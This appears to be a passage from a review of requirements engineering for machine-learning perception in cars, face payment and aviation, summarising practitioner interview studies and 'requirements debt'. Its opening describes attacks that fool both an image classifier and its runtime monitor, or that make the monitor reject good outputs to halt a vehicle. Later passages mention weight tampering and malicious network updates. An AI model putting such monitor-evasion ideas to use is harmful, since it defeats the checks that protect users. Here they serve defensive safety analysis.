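The 2021 benchmark included a standard adversarial attack. On everyday objects, two of the three monitors did worse than chance, and the best score on either set of images was only 0.19. The attack targeted only the classifier. An attacker who also has a copy of the monitor can search for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the monitor accepts. A check that doesn't use the image, such as a PIN for a payment, is harder to defeat this way.

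An attacker may also want the monitor to reject good outputs. In the runway experiment, the mildest level of noise made the image-statistics monitor reject 99.8% of images, although the network was right on 68% of them. If someone did this to a payment terminal, customers would have to use their cards. If a car's only fallback is to stop, the same attack could halt it in a motorway lane, so its requirements should include a way to reach the hard shoulder without the camera.

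## What have studies of practitioners found?

Few companies publish the requirements they write for learned components, so researchers mostly have to ask the engineers. In most of these studies, the researchers recorded interviews, labelled each passage of the transcripts with a short code such as "unclear target", and grouped the codes into themes. This method, called thematic analysis, can uncover problems that outsiders didn't know about, but it provides much weaker evidence of how common a problem is or whether it has hurt anyone.

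### Early workshops and interviews

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops with automotive engineers in Sweden and a survey of 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017. The workshop participants repeatedly raised "robustness", but they often used the word to mean "something you can trust". To give everyone a common starting point, the researchers used the example of a camera that detects animals, with the same four-cell table of outcomes used earlier for pedestrians. The participants then agreed that a robust detector should avoid both misses and false alarms in dusk, rain and glare. They didn't settle how many errors it may make, which accuracy measure a requirement should use, or whether a misclassification counts as a hardware failure, for which ISO 26262 has numerical limits.

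Of the 49 people surveyed, 20 worked mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine said their organisation regarded checking machine-learning features as particularly difficult, and only ten thought it was well prepared. The researchers recruited through their own network and LinkedIn groups, so the 49 were not a random sample. Even if they had been, ten of 49 would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 11% and 34%.

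The respondents rated simulated test cases as the most promising solution and adversarial attacks as the least urgent challenge, though only by a small margin. None of them claimed to be an expert in machine learning. Borg and colleagues also reviewed 64 papers and found that none of the proposed solutions addressed the difficulty of specifying requirements.

Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, asked the people who train the models. They interviewed four data scientists, two in research, one in the car industry and one in finance. Each author coded two transcripts and checked the other's coding. The data scientist in the car industry said that customers don't understand performance measures, and recommended "lift", which compares a classifier's precision with random choice:

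$$\text{lift}=\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{share of the class in the data}}$$

If 15% of people belong to a group and 60% of those the classifier picks out belong to it, the lift is 4. Lift is easier to explain to a customer than precision alone, but it can mislead. In the earlier example of label shift, precision fell from 83% to about 4% when pedestrians became rarer, so nearly all the reports were false alarms. Lift rose from about 8 to 43 over the same change.

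The data scientist also described a model that seemed to work well in development but was useless once deployed. Staff had entered the training data to satisfy their company's incentive scheme, so the data didn't reflect reality. Vogelsang and Borg conclude that engineers should specify requirements for data as they do for code. The data scientist doubted that this would help, since he has to work with whatever data exist. He also said that he is supposed to know in advance what a model will need under data protection law, when he may know only that it will use about 20 of 100 possible inputs.

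Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, surveyed research papers rather than practitioners. Of 140 relevant papers from 2015 to 2020, 38 were about using machine learning in safety-critical systems and 36 were about the safety of systems that contain it, although the team had suspected that researchers were putting machine learning into such systems faster than they were studying its safety. Most of the other papers used machine learning as a tool for safety analysis. Two transport conferences had hardly any papers on the safety of learned components, but the team searched those conferences for machine-learning terms without also requiring a word such as "safety", so it was bound to find more papers about uses. Paper counts are also poor evidence of how much safety work companies do without publishing it.

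### From the car to the training data

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. At least three researchers coded each transcript together, and a new group checked the codes. About 90% of the participants talked about breaking requirements down into smaller ones. One described starting with a limit of one collision in a billion hours and dividing it among the parts of the system.

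This becomes difficult when engineers have to set requirements for the data. One participant could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely labellers had to draw their boxes, because that depends on how the software uses the boxes. The requirement therefore goes to the developers, who have to work out what they need from the data, and details get lost in the process. Another participant's clients had sent clear, precise requirements that were impossible to meet with the data they supplied.

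Labels can be ambiguous. One company labels whether another vehicle is in the car's own lane, but during a lane change it isn't obvious which lane the car is in. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) covers data and annotation in more detail, but it draws on the same interviews, so it isn't independent support.

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people, including two academics. The five companies in the study included a telecoms firm and a maker of industrial cameras as well as car companies. The researchers identified 17 challenges from 194 statements. Four interviewees said they lacked guidelines for choosing training data, which the researchers attribute partly to undocumented habits. Six said that requirements for the data's variety or completeness were missing.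 One had worked with a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what it meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

The same gap affects runtime monitors. Five interviewees had trouble defining the measures and limits a monitor should use, and it was unclear how a network's confidence related to whether its output was correct. One company couldn't look inside its network because the supplier wouldn't disclose the details. Another interviewee objected that companies were moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when it should rest on both.

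Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, studied the instructions for labelling driving data. They held 19 interviews with people from six companies and four research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025, and analysed them by theme. One unresolved question was whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Interviewees also said that tight budgets and deadlines lowered quality. One reported that manual checks had fallen from 10% of labels to 5%. If 2,000 of 100,000 labels were wrong, random checks would find about 200 of them at the higher rate and 100 at the lower, so most of the errors would reach the training data either way.

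Another interviewee couldn't trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. This seems to conflict with Saeeda and colleagues' own description of current practice, in which companies keep traceable guidelines under version control. Probably practice differs between companies, or people under pressure don't always do what the process requires. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) mentions a related list of 18 recurring annotation errors, which practitioners saw as a "failure-mode catalogue". A team could use such a list to review its instructions before labelling starts.

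### Requirements debt

Saeeda and Abraham (2026) studied what happens to requirements after engineers have written them in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners and three academic researchers for about an hour each. The abstract gives 13 companies, but the list of interviewees contains only 11, because Volvo and Zenseact each appear twice.

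The analysis produced more than 800 coded passages. Two researchers coded independently and reached a kappa of 0.8. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If $p_e$ is 50%, a kappa of 0.8 means the coders agreed on 90% of passages. That is good agreement about how to classify people's statements, but it doesn't show that the statements were accurate.

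Programmers use "technical debt" for work they postpone by taking a shortcut and have to do later, usually at a higher cost. Requirements debt builds up when requirements are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or out of date. Saeeda and Abraham's main finding is that requirements fall behind as models, sensors and rules change, because teams change the system faster than they update the documents and repeat the checks. They describe 18 kinds of change, including these:

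| What changes | What falls behind |
|---|---|
| Retraining gives the network new behaviour | Written accuracy thresholds, and tests of the new behaviour |
| The system begins to predict where objects will go | Targets for prediction accuracy and reaction time, which people assume but don't write down |
| Countries adapt car-safety tests to their own needs | A single record of which requirements apply to which version of the car |
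| Engineers adopt new methods of risk analysis | Hazard ratings and the safety evidence based on them |

Sensor upgrades are an example of a functional change. If a new camera has a different resolution, range or field of view, engineers have to recalibrate the software that combines its images with radar or laser data. If they postpone this, or don't update the design and test documents to match, they build up what Saeeda and Abraham call interface and calibration debt.

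This could happen without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a car must recognise pedestrians from 50 metres, and labellers mark everyone who is at least 10 pixels wide. The old camera spreads 1,280 pixels over 60 degrees, so a person half a metre wide covers about 12 pixels at 50 metres and gets a label. The new camera spreads 1,920 pixels over 120 degrees, so the same person covers about 9 pixels and gets no label. The same labelling rule now produces training data that don't support the 50-metre requirement. If the test set followed that rule too, it would leave out the same people, and the test results wouldn't reveal the problem.

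The cybersecurity debt comes from new ways to get into the system. A software engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that somebody could manipulate a deep-learning model by changing its weights (its learned parameters). As cars exchange more data with other systems, attackers get more chances to do this, and older security requirements may not cover these attacks. Teams then put off both adding protection and testing it.

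Suppose a carmaker at first installs new networks only in its workshops, and requires that only authorised staff can use the installation tool. Later it starts sending networks to cars wirelessly. The test for the old requirement still passes, but nobody has required the car to check who sent the new network. That leaves the car open to a malicious update like the one in Zhao's example.

Retraining can also weaken a requirement gradually. A machine-learning engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that a new version may get worse at something only if a more important improvement elsewhere justifies it. This is reasonable for a single update, but if five updates in a row each lower recall for cyclists by one percentage point, recall could fall from 97% to 92% even though someone had justified every step. A fixed minimum recall for each kind of road user would prevent this if the team keeps it up to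 date and tests every version against it.

The paper has stronger evidence that requirements change than that documents fall behind. Nine of its 23 quotations come from the three academics, and most of the quotations describe only a change. The one on sensors, for instance, describes a move to adaptive cameras, lasers and thermal imaging but doesn't mention an outdated document. The argument that new computers make old verification results obsolete is based on a remark that computing will move to quantum machines. Saeeda and Abraham write that participants also described postponed validation, gaps in documents and lost links, but they don't say how many described each.

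Their explanation is still plausible, partly because the annotation study contains more direct accounts of the same problem, such as teams working from outdated instructions. Saeeda and Abraham suggest that companies keep a register of postponed checks. This would take little effort, but they haven't tested it.

### Where the studies agree

The best-supported finding is that engineers lose the connection between requirements for the whole car and requirements for its network and data. Practitioners told Habibullah and colleagues that details were lost between function and label, and told Heyn and colleagues that data selection was disconnected from requirements. Both studies led by Saeeda describe missing links between versions. The York survey of requirements research also supports this finding, as it found hardly any concrete solutions for traceability.

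The studies also consistently found that data requirements are hard to write. There is less evidence that engineers rarely write them down, since some companies keep labelling guidelines and one participant in Habibullah and colleagues' study specified many object classes in advance. None of the automotive studies counted how many requirements were written down.

Outside the car industry, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, measured how many requirements went unrecorded in a Brazilian government project to sort citizens' proposals by theme. From 43 project records, such as meeting notes and code changes, and interviews with six people, they reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria. The team had formally recorded only 40% of them. Records made at the time are better evidence than memories, but the first author worked on the project and analysed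 decisions he had taken part in. Of the 95 items, 62 were criteria for accepting or judging the system, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to requirements alone. A team building a car brake may well keep better records, because a faulty brake can injure people and a misfiled proposal can't.

A broader international survey, *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), found that project leaders and data scientists do most of the requirements work and most often record the requirements in interactive notebooks, which mix code, results and comments. Notebooks are convenient for experiments, but a safety assessor would struggle to trace a hazard through one.

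The evidence is mixed on whether teams set their targets after seeing results. One participant in Habibullah and colleagues' study expected to start with rough requirements and learn through testing exactly how the car should behave. In the Brazilian project, most requirements emerged after modelling had begun, and no shared threshold for acceptance ever emerged. But some clients in the automotive study fixed precise targets before anyone had looked at the data, and a data scientist told Vogelsang and Borg that a successful project needs a clear measure from the start.

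Refining a requirement through testing is also different from lowering it to match a result. A team that discovers in simulation that its car must handle people on scooters understands the hazard better. But if a team measures a miss rate of 7% and then sets the limit at 8%, it still doesn't know whether 8% is safe. The interviews contain several accounts of refinement but none of a team lowering its target, which people might be reluctant to admit to a researcher.

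Other findings come from one study each. Heyn and colleagues report that a supplier's secrecy prevented engineers from analysing how a network fails, and Saeeda and Abraham report trouble with safety tests that differ between countries. These findings are specific enough to be credible, but each may describe only one company.

### Face payment and aviation

A search of research preprints found no interview study of the engineers who build face-payment systems, though it could have missed work published only in journals or by companies. The closest study, *What If My Face Gets Scanned Without Consent* (2026), interviewed older adults about paying by face, palm or fingerprint, including why users chose these methods, why non-users avoided them, and what both groups would improve. Their answers could help a company decide what customers need, such as a clear way to refuse a scan, but they don't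 show how its engineers choose a false match rate or decide which attacks to test.

Similar searches found no interview study of aviation engineers either. Delseny and colleagues include engineers from Airbus, Thales and Safran, but their white paper presents the group's own analysis, not a study of other practitioners. The 2017 survey had 14 respondents from aerospace, but its published results don't separate their answers from those of other industries. One experienced aerospace manager commented that when a classifier is wrong, "it becomes a hazard and the system must be prepared for it". This is one person's opinion, but it fits the aviation prototypes with monitors and stored exceptions.

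The automotive findings may not apply to face payment or aircraft collision avoidance. A face-payment company can use FIDO's published limits, and the engineers of the collision-avoidance network had a table of correct scores, so their main difficulties with requirements may be different.

### Opinions and outcomes

The samples are small. If one engineer in ten had met a particular problem, a random sample of 19 would include nobody who had met it about 14% of the time, and a random sample of four about 66% of the time. The actual samples weren't random, because researchers found many participants through their own contacts. Habibullah and colleagues heard few new themes after the fifth of their seven interviews, which suggests they had covered most of what this group would say, but engineers in Germany, China or the United States might have raised other problems.

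The studies are also not fully independent, because several share authors or draw on the same companies. Markus Borg is an author of the papers on the 2018 workshops and the data-scientist interviews, and of the study by Habibullah and colleagues. Eric Knauss is an author of that study too, as well as the annotation study and the study of training data and monitors. Employees of Zenseact and Kognic helped write the study by Habibullah and colleagues, and both companies provided interviewees for Saeeda and Abraham. When several of these papers report the same problem, some of the agreement may come from the same people or companies.

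The automotive studies mostly report what people believe and remember. The closest they come to an outcome is one interviewee's estimate, in the annotation study, that correcting errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. Saeeda and Abraham write that requirements debt increases false alarms and missed detections, but they didn't measure either. They recommend that later researchers follow projects over time and measure the effect on reliability.

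None of these studies shows that better elicitation led to fewer failures, because none compared the failures of teams that elicited requirements in different ways. The REAL experiment with an automatic brake counted simulated collisions, but it made no such comparison.
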